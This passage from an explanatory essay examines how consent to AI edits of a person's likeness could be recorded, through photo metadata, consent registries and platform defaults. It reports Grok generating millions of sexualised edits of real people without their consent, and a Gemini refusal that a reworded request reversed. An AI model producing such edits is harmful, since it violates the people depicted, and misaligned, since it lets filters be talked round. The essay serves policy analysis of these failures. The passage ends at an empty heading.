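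These figures probably overstate how often publishers' photos carry metadata. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) explains that the crawler takes the lead photo from up to 20 recent articles per site, and a lead photo is the one most likely to come from an agency that has filled in the credit. The crawler cannot tell stripped metadata from metadata that nobody embedded. Publishers strip some metadata, and so do content delivery networks, which resize images and send them to readers.

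News sites can avoid losing photo metadata. In 2019 the company IMATAG found credit metadata on none of USA Today's images, and by 2026 Metawatch found it on 95% of the newspaper's sampled photos. Over four runs in 2026, however, eighteen publishers went from some metadata to none, and nine went from none to some.

Consent data is even rarer, based on the available counts. Metawatch does not track Model Release Status, and photographers rarely need releases for news pictures. It does look for CAWG's training assertion, and earlier in 2026 it found one at only one of 502 publishers, IPTC itself, which had four such images.

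Personal photos may carry more or less metadata than news photos. They seldom have an agency's credit to preserve, and they pass through phones, messaging apps and social networks, none of which Metawatch samples. But if phone makers signed every picture by default and the big platforms kept the signatures, Content Credentials could become more common on personal photos than on news photos. The news industry has a financial reason to keep metadata and a standard more than thirty years old, yet it still loses most of it.

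### Ana's photo from camera to editor

Consent information can disappear even if Ben is unusually careful. Suppose his software signs the party photo, and he uses a free-text field to note that Ana does not want AI edits of herself.

| Step | Ben's note | Content Credentials | What an editor could learn about Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben saves the photo | Present | Valid | She refuses, according to Ben |
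| Ben sends Carla the original file | Present | Valid | The same |
| Carla posts it, and the platform makes a smaller copy | Gone, unless the platform copies it over | Gone or broken, unless the platform signs a new manifest | Usually nothing |
| Dev takes a screenshot | Gone | Gone | Nothing |
| Dev uploads the screenshot to an editor | Nothing to read | Nothing to read | Nothing |
| The editor returns the changed picture | Still missing | Perhaps a new manifest naming the editor | Nothing |

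The third step depends on the platform. If it copies the headers but resizes the picture, Ben's note survives, but the hash in his manifest no longer matches, so a validator will report a problem. A platform that supports the standard can avoid this by signing a new manifest that lists Ben's original as an ingredient. The screenshot creates a new file from what is on the screen, so it loses Ben's note and manifest whatever the platform's policy. Dev may not be trying to hide anything, since many people save pictures that way out of habit.

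In the last step, Dev's picture may gain a valid signed history that begins with his screenshot. Nothing in it would be false.

Dev can also add information to the file, so if services relaxed their rules for photos marked "Unlimited Model Releases", he could type those words himself. Signing would not prevent this, because a tool's signature can be valid even when the file contains a false statement from its user. Rights information may mislead a model even when it is true, as the line about copyright seems to have done in Ren's study.

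The service should therefore treat an embedded refusal differently from an embedded permission. Dev could have removed a refusal and had no reason to add one, so the service should believe one that is still there, just as it should believe a requester who admits that Ana said no. A permission should count for little unless the service can confirm it with her. Missing metadata should count for almost nothing. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, points out that the absence of C2PA data can lower trust in an image, but if personal photos resembled Metawatch's sample, a service that treated its absence as suspicious would suspect more than 99% of them.

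This limits what an embedded refusal can do. The service should refuse a sexual edit even without metadata, so Ben's note changes nothing in that case. For a new hairstyle, which a service might otherwise allow, the note could lead it to refuse if the requester uploads the original file. The people most likely to do so are Ben and the friends he sent it to, so the note is better at preventing thoughtless edits than malicious ones.

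### Recovering lost data

World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* lists metadata stripping among the standard's technical hurdles. C2PA's supporters reply that the data can be recovered. Software keeps a copy of the manifest in an online store, which C2PA's architecture allows, and uses the picture to find it. One method is a watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels that encodes an identifier. Another is a fingerprint, a short description computed from how the picture looks, so that a resized copy gives nearly the same result as the original. Supporters call a manifest with this kind of backup a durable credential.

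With either method, an editor might be able to trace Dev's screenshot back to Ben's manifest and the note inside it. The stored copy could also link to Ana's current answer, providing the address needed for a live permission check, which a screenshot alone lacks. This is the most convincing answer to the problem of stripping, and it would be useful even if it worked only most of the time.

But it works only if Ben's software stores the manifest and Dev's editor searches the right store. Heavy cropping or deliberate tampering can damage a watermark. A fingerprint adds nothing to the picture that someone could remove, but it matches by resemblance. If Ben took five nearly identical shots and Ana approved one, a fingerprint search could return her permission for the wrong picture. The store's operator would also receive a query about every photo that people upload for editing, including harmless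 ones.

Even a perfect search could not find Ana's agreement to an edit, because the current standards have no field for it. Even with such a field, each record would apply to only one photograph. If another guest also photographed Ana, her refusal in Ben's file would not apply to that picture. Covering both pictures would require a permission linked to Ana herself rather than to a file.

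## Registries of permission and refusal

A consent registry is a database in which people record whether and how AI systems may use their likeness. Ana's entry is linked to her rather than to a particular file, so it covers Ben's photo, the other guest's photo and Dev's screenshot.

Ana enrols by proving who she is, usually with an identity document and a short video of her face. If the registry skipped that step, Dev could enrol in her name and give himself permission. She then chooses her terms, and the registry stores them in a form software can read. When Dev uploads the party photo, the editor has to identify whose terms to fetch. It can look up a name, if it has one, or compute a feature vector for each face the edit would change and search the registry for similar vectors. The registry returns a permission, a refusal, a set of conditions or nothing. The editor compares that result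 with Dev's request, then makes the edit, declines it or passes the request on to Ana.

A name is easy to look up, but the party photo doesn't contain one, and only Dev can supply it. The face is already in the photo, but searching by face requires a database of faces and sometimes finds the wrong person.

### Looking up a name

The best-known registry, the Human Consent Registry, appears to be organised by name. It belongs to RSL Media, a nonprofit that the actor Cate Blanchett and three co-founders launched in May 2026, and it opened to the public on 23 June at an event in the European Parliament. According to the launch announcement, IT Business Net's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026), an entry covers a person's name, image, likeness, voice, movement and other personal attributes. People can register themselves for free, and those with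 an agent or a guild can have requests sent to that agent or guild.

Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches 'Human Consent Registry' to Help Protect Your Likeness* describes the enrolment form, which is open to people in the United States and the European Union. The form asks for details such as name, profession, and a website or social media account. The person then picks one of three settings, coloured like a traffic light: prohibited, permitted with terms, or permitted. They receive a Human Consent ID that AI systems can check. RSL Media has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation, and its *Protect Human Creativity* gives permission, credit, payment and limits as examples of terms.

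The registry grew out of Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a format in which publishers state the terms for using their web pages. Examples in the RSL Standard include a licence that charges a program each time it collects pages from a site and one that allows free reuse with visible credit and a link. RSL Media's version applies to a person wherever their likeness appears, but AI systems can still discover it through a website. According to *Rsl media human consent standard* (2026), they find the declaration through robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may collect, and then check it against the registry.

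That route suits a company gathering training data from the web. Dev's photo comes from his phone, so no website or robots.txt is involved. The editor would have to query the registry directly, and none of the details Gizmodo lists on the form are visible in a picture of a woman at a party.

The three settings are also a crude way to decide whether to allow an edit. If Ana chooses "permitted", she gives the open-ended consent that Pistilli and Trevelin object to, and that Benn thinks can't cover a sexual edit. If she chooses "prohibited", an editing tool that follows her setting will also refuse to change her hair in her own selfie, unless it can confirm that she is the one asking. "Permitted with terms" is the most useful setting because the terms can include asking her. Nikki Hexum, the chief executive, described the registry at its launch as partly a safe way to reach the person.

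HAND ID, an older scheme, also uses an identifier, but it is meant for people who want to license their likeness, such as athletes with sponsorship rights. According to *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes*, the company HAND launched it in 2024, and the International Organization for Standardization recognised it as a technical standard a year later. It gives real people, their likenesses and animated characters a digital object identifier, the kind of permanent code that academic journals give their articles. The code lets buyers tell apart people with the same name, but an editor can't use it until someone has worked out which code belongs to the face in the photo.

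### OpenAI's list for public figures

OpenAI has run a refusal-only list since 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o and replaced its blanket limits on public figures with an opt-out, as The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at the company, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" to protect. The company still has to make a similar decision, because it must judge whether a person who fills in the form is a public figure.

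An August 2025 copy of OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* contains two rules. Public figures could use a form to stop the model from depicting them from a text prompt, and users could not edit images of any real person without that person's explicit consent. The second rule, which protected Ana, was stricter, but it came with no list, form or other way for OpenAI to learn what she wanted. The list for public figures covered pictures made from a written description, where the person's name is usually in the request and easy to look up.

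In its safety document for Images 2.5, OpenAI includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the attacks it tests against, but it doesn't mention checking against a list of people who have opted out. The document is a summary, so OpenAI may still use the list, but outsiders can't tell whether it applies to uploaded photos.

### Looking up a face

YouTube already searches for faces on a large scale with its likeness detection tool, which looks for videos in which AI may have generated or altered a creator's face. According to YouTube, channel owners and managers over 18 can enrol with a government ID and a selfie video, and verification takes up to five days. The system builds a template of the creator's face from the selfie and the creator's own videos, then searches each newly uploaded video once, much as YouTube's Content ID system searches for copyrighted material.

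Possible matches go into a list for the creator to review. The creator can ask for removal under the privacy rules, make a copyright claim, or leave the video up. YouTube doesn't grant every removal request, and it considers whether a video is parody or satire. The list may also include real footage of the creator, which the privacy rules don't cover.

A false match wastes only a few seconds of a YouTube creator's time, because a person looks at every result before anything happens. An AI image editor has to answer Dev while he waits, with nobody reviewing the match. YouTube also stores what a creator looks like but not which uses the creator permits, and the creator decides about each video after it is public. YouTube's system doesn't detect a picture that Dev keeps on his phone or posts on another site.

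A research project at the National University of Singapore tries to join faces to terms and to do the check before generation. NUS FinTech Lab's *Accordent* (2026) describes a first prototype, released in July 2026:

1. A representative of the person registers the likeness, with identity verification, and writes the terms in ODRL, a standard language for permissions, prohibitions and time limits. Until someone activates a set of terms, the answer is no.
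2. Before generating anything, the AI service asks Accordent about the likeness. The system compares faces, in both the uploaded picture and the generated frames, so it doesn't depend on the requester giving a name.
3. If the terms allow the use, Accordent stores an encrypted copy of the agreement on IPFS, a network that finds each file by a code computed from its contents. The AI service records that code, a signature and the time on a blockchain from its own account, so it can't later deny having done so. The same details go into the picture's Content Credentials.
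4. A platform, court or regulator can later extract those details, fetch the agreement, and check that it is genuine and unchanged.

Checking the generated picture as well as the upload is a good idea, and the other schemes don't include it. If Dev asks the editor to put a particular celebrity's arm around Ana, the celebrity's face appears only in the generated picture.

The last step stores the agreement in the file, so a screenshot loses it. A verifier can read the agreement without contacting Accordent, which is convenient, but won't find out if Ana has since changed her mind. The lab also says that its default of no consent makes it possible to prove that a use was never authorised. A missing record would prove only that nobody registered an agreement, because Ana might have given Ben permission in person.

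Accordent's intended users are public figures, performers and estates, for whom a representative can register. Ana doesn't have one.

### Lists of known images

Some registries store a hash, a short code computed from a particular picture, rather than a name or a face. StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, does this for intimate images. An adult who fears that someone will share such an image selects it on their own phone or computer, which computes the hash. Only the hash leaves the device. Companies including Meta, TikTok, Reddit and Microsoft's Bing use the hashes to find copies.

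For photographs, this hash is the kind of fingerprint used to recover a lost manifest. StopNCII uses PDQ, a method from Meta that describes the broad pattern of light and dark in 256 bits. Software usually counts two pictures as the same if their hashes differ in about 31 bits or fewer, while the hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128.

An image editor could use the list to refuse to work on an intimate picture that someone has already reported. The list would not help with the party photo, because Ana has no reason to report a picture of herself in ordinary clothes. The sexualised version that Dev wants does not exist yet, so no one can have computed its hash. If he makes it and Ana gets a copy, she can report it, and participating platforms can then catch further copies. But if Dev asks the editor for a different pose, the new picture may differ enough to have a different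 hash.

Ana can't solve this by reporting all her photos in advance. Platforms use the list of reported photos to take pictures down, so she would be asking them to remove her holiday photos. She would also miss every photo of her she has never seen, including Ben's.

### Who has enrolled and who checks

StopNCII has something that the consent registries lack, which is a public list of large companies that use it.

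| System | How it finds a person | People enrolled | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Consent Registry | Apparently by name or ID | No published figure | No AI company has announced that it does |
| Accordent | Face | No published figure | Prototype, with no announced users |
| YouTube likeness detection | Face | No published figure | YouTube, for uploaded videos |
| OpenAI's opt-out list | Probably by name | No published figure | OpenAI, with no published detail |

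The Human Consent Foundation lists as supporters the agency CAA, the Music Artists Coalition and ten people from the film world, including Tom Hanks and Meryl Streep. None of them makes an image editor. The foundation's website says that AI systems check the registry before using protected rights. At the launch, Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness* described this check in the future tense, which still seems more accurate.

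### False matches in a registry of 10 million faces

Suppose that a popular registry holds 10 million faces and that an editor searches it for everyone in an uploaded photo. Let *r* be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people, and *N* the number of faces in the registry. An unregistered person then gets *Nr* false matches on average. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one is

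1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≈ 1 − *e*<sup>−*Nr*</sup>.

| False matches | Average per unregistered face | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One per million comparisons | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| One per 100 million | 0.1 | About 10% |
| One per 530 million | 0.02 | About 2% |

A false match rate of one in a million makes a registry of 10 million people useless, because almost every unregistered face will match several strangers. The same rate is excellent when a phone compares its owner's face with one stored template.

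The effect of a false match depends on the stranger's terms. If the stranger refused all edits, Ana can't try a new hairstyle on her own photo. If the stranger allowed them, Dev gets his edit of Ana because someone else gave permission. If 5% of the 10 million allow new hairstyles, an unregistered face has about a 39% chance of matching at least one of those 500,000 people at a rate of one false match per million comparisons, and a 0.5% chance at one per 100 million.

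Even at the better rate, most matches are wrong if few people have enrolled. A registry of 10 million people would hold about 1.3% of the roughly 790 million inhabitants of the United States and the European Union. If people upload 100,000 faces at random from that population, about 1,300 are in the registry. Of the other 98,700, about 9,400 get a false match at a rate of one per 100 million comparisons. Even if the search finds every registered person, only about 12% of the faces with a match belong to someone who enrolled. Raising that share to 95% would take an error rate of about one in 14 billion.

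The third row of the table comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software from around the world. When NIST searches a database of 1.6 million people, it sets each algorithm's threshold so that three in 1,000 searches for someone who isn't in the database return a false match, or about one per 530 million comparisons. On police mugshots, the best algorithms still find more than 99% of the people who are in it. So the software is better than the one-in-a-million example suggests, at least with posed, well-lit portraits. The algorithms do worse on poor photos, such as a shot of a face at the back of a dim party.

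The averages also hide large differences between groups. In 2019 Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of NIST tested 189 algorithms on 18 million images of 8.5 million people, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. By country of birth, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. They were usually higher for women than for men, and for children and the elderly than for other adults. Several algorithms from China did not have the high rates for East Asians, which suggests that the training data matter. Some of the search algorithms showed no detectable difference, so the gap is avoidable, but a registry operator would have to choose one of those algorithms and test it.

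If Ana belongs to a group whose false match rate is 100 times that of the group used to set the threshold, her rate is one per million instead of one per 100 million. In a registry of 10 million people, she would get 10 false matches on average, compared with 0.1 for someone in the other group. The registry would usually work for that person. For Ana, it would block ordinary edits if her lookalikes had refused permission, or allow edits she hadn't agreed to if they had granted it.

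Asking for a name can reduce false matches. If Dev says that the woman is Ana Silva, and 1,000 people with that name have enrolled, the editor needs 1,000 comparisons instead of 10 million. At one false match per million comparisons, the average number of false matches falls to 0.001. This is a sound way to confirm a permission, because Dev has to name someone whose face also matches. To find a refusal, the editor must still search everyone, because Dev can give a wrong name or none. Neither method works for identical twins, because NIST found that almost no algorithm can tell them apart. The editor could distinguish them only by sending the request to the contact details that each twin registered.

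### Storing the faces of people who want protection

People hiding from a violent partner are among those with the most reason to refuse edits, but to register they must hand over an image of their face, their legal name and their contact details. Gizmodo gave a milder warning about the Human Consent Registry, telling readers that they would be giving a lot of personal data to a third party. If thieves copy the database, the people in it cannot replace their faces as they would a password.

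Operators can limit the damage by storing less data. YouTube keeps a creator's name, selfie video and face template for up to three years after their last sign-in, and deletes them when the creator turns the feature off. A registry of refusals could store even less, such as Ana's feature vector and the word "no". She would have to prove that the face is hers, which a liveness check can do, but she wouldn't have to give her name. Anyone who stole her entry could still compare it with photos of her, but would not get her address.

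Recording permission requires more personal data than recording refusal, because someone has to be able to contact the person pictured about a particular request. A registry that stored contact details only for people who want to receive requests would keep the most vulnerable people out of the most sensitive part of the database.

As with ConsenShare, the search also affects people who never enrolled. YouTube's system scans the faces of everyone in a video, including children, to find enrolled creators. YouTube says it immediately discards the data on faces that don't match and can't identify anyone who hasn't signed up. That is a good answer to the fear of a permanent record, but it doesn't mean those people agreed to be scanned. For them, YouTube says it relies on "legitimate interests", a ground in European data protection law that doesn't require consent. An AI editor that checked for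 refusals would have to make the same choice about scanning everyone in a photograph.

### Nobody has to look

No registry of this kind can make an AI company consult it. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) made this point two days after the launch, as heise online's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* had in May, when the specification was public but unfinished. RSL Media's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written before the registry opened, was less careful. It told estates that the organisation published their rules in a form that AI systems "cannot ignore", but AI systems can ignore them. Robots.txt, which the scheme builds on, is also voluntary, and some bots disregard it.

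At the launch, Blanchett conceded the limitation and argued that a registry could give regulators evidence once binding rules exist, according to Henning in *Cate Blanchett launches AI ‘consent’ tool in Parliament*. *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU* (Newman, 2026) reported that the registry would keep timestamped records of consent and of later uses. RSL Media argues more generally that standards come before laws, citing examples such as Creative Commons licences, which people used before courts recognised them.

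*A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Venable, says the standard gives nobody a new right to sue, but a registry entry documents what a person wanted, which could help a claim under existing law. The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, could make a company's failure to check the registry more costly. Venable also expects responsible companies to check it to protect their reputations, and studios may like having one place to ask.

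I find the evidence argument stronger for performers than for Ana. A performer's claim is about a paid use that lawyers can trace, while Ana's harm comes from a picture that Dev may show to six people.

A registry may also expose the people it serves to pressure. Venable warns that a studio or distributor could require a performer to choose a broad permission as a condition of a contract, making "allowed with terms" a standard concession. The registry would then hold a valid entry that the performer did not freely choose, and an editor reading it could not tell.

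### People who never enrol

If an editor treats a missing entry as permission, every registry becomes an opt-out list. OpenAI took this approach with celebrities when it launched Sora 2, then announced a switch to opt-in after users made many inappropriate videos, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston*. A joint statement with Hollywood representatives promised stronger guardrails for people who do not opt in, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*.

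An AI editor may misread a missing registry entry, and a registry can prevent this by defining what a missing entry means, as Accordent does by treating it as a no. If an editor applied that default to every edit, Ana couldn't brighten a photo of herself until she had registered, so an editor would do better to follow its ordinary rule for each kind of edit when it finds no entry.

A recorded refusal then matters only for mild edits, as a note in the file does, while a recorded permission matters for serious ones, where relying on a lookalike's entry does the most harm. A registry is therefore safest when it is used to contact Ana, and her live answer decides any serious edit.

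Private individuals have little reason to enrol before something happens to them, since few expect a colleague to edit their party photo. The Human Consent Registry is free and open to anyone in the places it covers, but its publicity comes from film stars, who know that people want to copy them. A million enrolments would cover about one in 790 people in the United States and the European Union. The ConsenShare survey also found that many people would hesitate to hand over photos of their faces.

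Competing registries would divide even that number. Venable counts at least five other schemes for stating AI permissions, most of them for web content. An editor that checked only one registry would miss people who had enrolled in another. Ana is much more likely to have a social media account than an entry in any of them, and a setting on that account would take her one tap.

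## Platform rules and default settings

An account setting protects the person in a photo only if the platform offers one and its AI editor applies it. When no setting applies, the platform's rules determine what other users can do with the picture.

### Written rules at five companies

Grok's developer, xAI, now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, but most of the events below happened under the old name. The table compares the company's rules with those of three others.

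| Company | Prohibited for everyone | Permitted with consent | How the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images that break its rules on sexual content | Any edit of a real person, under its August 2025 policy | No check described for image edits |
| Google | People or faces, if a developer using Imagen excludes them | Removing a hijab, according to one refusal by Gemini | Gemini's own judgement, which a reworded request reversed |
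| xAI | Sexual content involving minors, and undressing real people | Explicit images of real people, according to one statement | No check described |
| Meta | Violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people | Pictures of public Instagram users, with silence counting as consent until July 2026 | An account setting, for a feature Meta has withdrawn |

xAI's statements conflict. In November 2026 the company declared that explicit images of real people "made without their consent" have no place on X or in Grok, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reported for the Associated Press. That wording leaves room for explicit images of people who agree. In April, however, X's safety team said it prohibits "using our tools to undress real people", with no such exception. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months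 After xAI Pledge* quotes the April statement and adds that xAI's terms allow Grok to generate "sexual situations". Elon Musk, who controls the company, has said that Grok should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults.

At its 2026 developer conference, Apple demonstrated an editor that turns any photo of a person into a new photorealistic picture from a typed description. In *Generating Images of Real People Without Their Consent*, on Apple's developer forum, the member jouzas called this creepy and asked Apple to at least show a warning about the ethics. We can't tell from one complaint about a demonstration which requests Apple's software refuses. The warning would be weaker than Venice's tick box, since Dev would not have to declare anything, but it might stop someone who hadn't thought about Ana.

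### An edit button on every photo

By April 2025, people using X's mobile app could edit a picture with Grok by pressing and holding it, according to Roboin's *How to prevent your images from being edited with Grok* (2025). That year, xAI launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content.

On 25 December 2025 Musk advertised a much more visible version of X's image editing feature. An "Edit image" button appeared when someone moved the mouse over a picture on X's website, whoever had posted it. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes Musk's video, in which a user adds two children to a photo of a couple. X did not notify people when someone edited their pictures, and Roboin found no setting that turned the button off. Some artists vowed to stop uploading their work.

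Around the same time, Grok apparently began fulfilling large numbers of requests to alter photos that other people had posted, Fortune (2026) reported. Many users asked it to put women in transparent or minimal clothing. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a blue string bikini. Baltimore, which sued xAI the following March, called this a "public endorsement" of Grok's ability to make revealing edits of real people.

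### How many images Grok made

From a random sample of 20,000 images generated by Grok, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that about 3 million of Grok's images, or 65%, were sexualised, Stempel (2026) reported for Reuters. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate of at least 1.8 million, or 41%. The newspaper counted only sexualised images of women, while CCDH also included men and children. The percentages imply similar totals, about 4.4 million posts for the newspaper and 4.6 million for CCDH, so the estimates differ mainly because of which images each counted.

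Sampling error has little effect on CCDH's overall figure. With a random sample of 20,000 images, the margin of error on 65% is about two thirds of a percentage point, or some 30,000 images. CCDH's estimate that 23,000 images showed children is less precise. It corresponds to about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 18,000 and 28,000. Mistakes in judging age or sexual content could put it outside that range.

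The reports also differ on how long this took. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives CCDH's period as eight days, but Social Media Today cites a CCDH rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, which would take 11 days to reach 3 million. Reaching 3 million in eight days would require about 260 images a minute.

Bloomberg reported a lower rate of 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour, or about 112 a minute. According to Social Media Today, Grok reached that rate at one stage of the trend, so multiplying it would not give a reliable total for the whole episode.

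These estimates describe what the pictures showed, not how many of the people in them had agreed. Comparing CCDH's 65% with the 3% that Fontana and colleagues found in February and March also can't measure the effect of X's later restrictions, because their study counted only requests for sexualised edits of real people that an annotator had confirmed.

### What X restricted, and where

X first limited Grok's image features to paying users. Kapoor (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* that X announced broader measures on 14 January 2026. The table includes a switch that X added in March.

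| Measure | What it covered | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Paying users only, early January | Free users' requests in public replies to Grok | Editing on the desktop site, in the mobile app's long-press menu and in the separate Grok app |
| No edits that put real people in revealing clothing, 14 January | Requests to Grok's account on X, in every country | The separate Grok app and website |
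| No newly generated images of real people in revealing clothing, 14 January | Grok's account and Grok inside X, where such images are illegal | Other countries, and the separate app and website |
| A switch to block edits, March | One photo at a time, and only requests that tag Grok | Other ways of editing, and every photo whose poster leaves the switch off |

TechSpot described the gaps in the paywall, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains how the two January measures differed. Blum-Dumontet criticized X for blocking such edits only where they are illegal. That criticism fits the rule on generated images, but the rule on edits, as written, applied everywhere.

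The rule on edits matters more for Ana than the geographic block does. An image model has probably never learned her face, so Dev needs to give it a photo. Many users can get a picture of a film star by typing a name, so the block mostly concerns famous people. It also depends on where the user is, so it doesn't protect a British actor when someone in a country without such a law makes the request.

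On 15 January, Grok's separate app and its website were still producing photorealistic nude images of real people, even in the UK, according to reports from WIRED, Bellingcat and The Verge that Futurism collected. Reuters reporters were still obtaining sexualised edits at the end of the month.

A group of attorneys general called on xAI to explain how it would give every X user control over whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images Generated By Grok*). The switch X added in March to block Grok from editing photos only partly meets this demand. X put it among the upload options, next to the content warnings, and left it off by default, according to AI Productivity's *X Lets You Block Grok From Editing Your Photos*. Weatherbed, who checked the switch for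 The Verge, found in the small print that it blocks only requests made by tagging Grok.

At best, then, the switch signals to Grok what the poster wants. Carla could have used it when she posted the party photo, but Ana could not. Even if Carla had used it, Dev could have saved the photo and uploaded it to Grok himself.

### WIRED's findings in June

In June 2026 WIRED examined hundreds of public links to Grok Imagine creations and found that dozens led to sexualised images and videos. Some showed real women who had not consented, including celebrities and the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. Some of this material had appeared on X only days earlier.

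WIRED's figure of dozens out of hundreds does not give an overall rate, because WIRED saw only public links and Grok keeps creations private by default. The journalists also asked rival tools for similar pictures. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused, while Gemini refused one request and then produced an image of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand. That picture shows how a nudity filter can miss a scene that viewers would find sexual.

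Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, and fewer such images were appearing on X. Users on Reddit and on deepfake forums complained that Grok had become stricter. But Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that xAI had not shown that its new safeguards worked.

The improvement weakens an argument that xAI made the next month, when it sued one of its users in July. Novak (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* that the company called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". The company also said it had helped the police arrest at least 244 users over child sexual abuse material. Users did make the requests, but if the company's filters reduced the number of undressing images, that number had also depended on the company's choices.

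### The lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon

Virginia and Oregon filed separate lawsuits on 23 November 2026 against SpaceX, X and the companies formerly known as xAI. Both states allege, under their consumer protection laws, that the companies misled the public about their safeguards against non-consensual sexual images. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Virginia alleges that the companies removed industry-standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. According to its complaint, Grok's published system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message) included the instruction to "assume good intent". If so, this was also a default setting, and it resolved doubts about consent in Dev's favour.

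Virginia also alleges that X's January statements were false or misleading because people could still make such images on the separate app and website. It says the paywall "simply made that generation profitable". *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, from the Virginia Attorney General's Office, reports Attorney General Jay Jones's claim that the company wrongly assured Virginians that their images would be safe on X. This complaint covers people who posted photos as well as people who used Grok, so it comes closer to Ana's position, though she might not have an X account.

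Oregon goes further, arguing that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). A company could answer a claim about misleading statements by promising less, but that would not answer Oregon's additional claim.

Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon up to $25,000. The totals depend on what a court counts as one violation. Ten misleading statements would cost at most $25,000 in Virginia and $250,000 in Oregon, a tiny fraction of the $530 million that SpaceX had set aside for legal liabilities connected with Grok. If a court found 100,000 violations, the maximum would be $250 million in Virginia and $2.5 billion in Oregon. Both states also want a court order against the alleged practices. Its wording may matter more than the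 fine, because a court could order accurate statements about safeguards without requiring any check on consent.

The company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that such users should face prosecution. New Mexico also sued, and MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on 1 December that the state had named Musk as a defendant. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the companies ignored warnings from staff.

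### Muse Image and public Instagram accounts

Meta's Muse Image raised the same question about defaults for people who had never encountered a "spicy mode". Its short-lived tagging feature treated adults with public Instagram accounts as available unless they opted out. In a statement that Axios quoted, J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen accused Meta of choosing "the creepiest possible path".

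Meta replied that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. This did not address Branch's objection that a person's face could become "raw material" for someone else's experiment, which would apply even to a harmless picture of someone on a horse. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, told Axios that the company was listening and considering its next steps. Meta then withdrew the feature.

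Meta could have learned very little from the opt-out about what people wanted. Suppose that 90 of every 100 account holders would object to strangers using their likeness, and that a fifth of those 90 found the setting in time to opt out. The other 72 would have stayed silent, along with the 10 who didn't mind. Only about 12% of the silent accounts would have belonged to people who didn't mind, barely more than the 10% among all account holders. Silence is good evidence of consent only when nearly everyone who objects has found the setting, which is implausible a few days after launch.

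Meta withdrew the tag, so Dev cannot use it to find pictures. But Muse Image still edits photos that users supply, so he can upload the party photo himself.

### Does a public account imply permission?

The best argument that a public account signals consent to AI editing starts from the owner's choice. Instagram lets people keep their accounts private, and someone who chooses a public one knows that strangers will see her pictures and may save them. She may even want them to spread. On this view, AI editing is just another thing that strangers do with public photos.

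A consent signal is informative only if people who would agree give it more often than people who would refuse. An account's public or private setting controls who can see photos, and it has no option to let people view them but not edit them. A baker who needs customers to find her shop, or an actor who has to be visible to casting directors, will keep a public account whether or not they mind strangers changing their face. Many people also chose the setting years before typed instructions could alter a photo, so they can't have had this use in mind.

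The account may also belong to someone other than the person pictured, as Carla's does in Ana's case. Even a celebrity's public account adds little evidence of consent. If a service allows a cartoon of a senator, it does so because of her office, and that would still be the reason if her account were private.

If an account is public, the service may show its photographs to other users. To treat those users as having permission to edit the photographs, a company would need a separate setting for edits that stays off until the account holder turns it on.

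### The case for turning edits of people off by default

An off-by-default rule applies opt-in to every recognisable person in a photo. Dev can still change the background.

This puts the work on Dev, who always knows he is asking for an edit, while Ana may not know the photo exists.

The order of events on X supports keeping editing off by default. The 3 million images CCDH reported appeared within days, and the switch that was supposed to prevent some of them arrived about two months later. A service that starts with editing off can relax the rule once it has seen how people behave, but if it starts with editing on and tightens the rule later, people will already have copied the pictures.

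Some determined abusers will find another tool whatever the default, which is why critics say defaults make little difference. But defaults also affect people who use a tool because it is in front of them, and this seems to describe many of the people who made these images. X's mobile app had offered the same kind of edit for at least eight months before the flood of images, which began only after X had put a button on every picture and Musk had advertised it. The comparison isn't clean, because Grok also seems to have become more willing to grant requests in late December.

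### The case against

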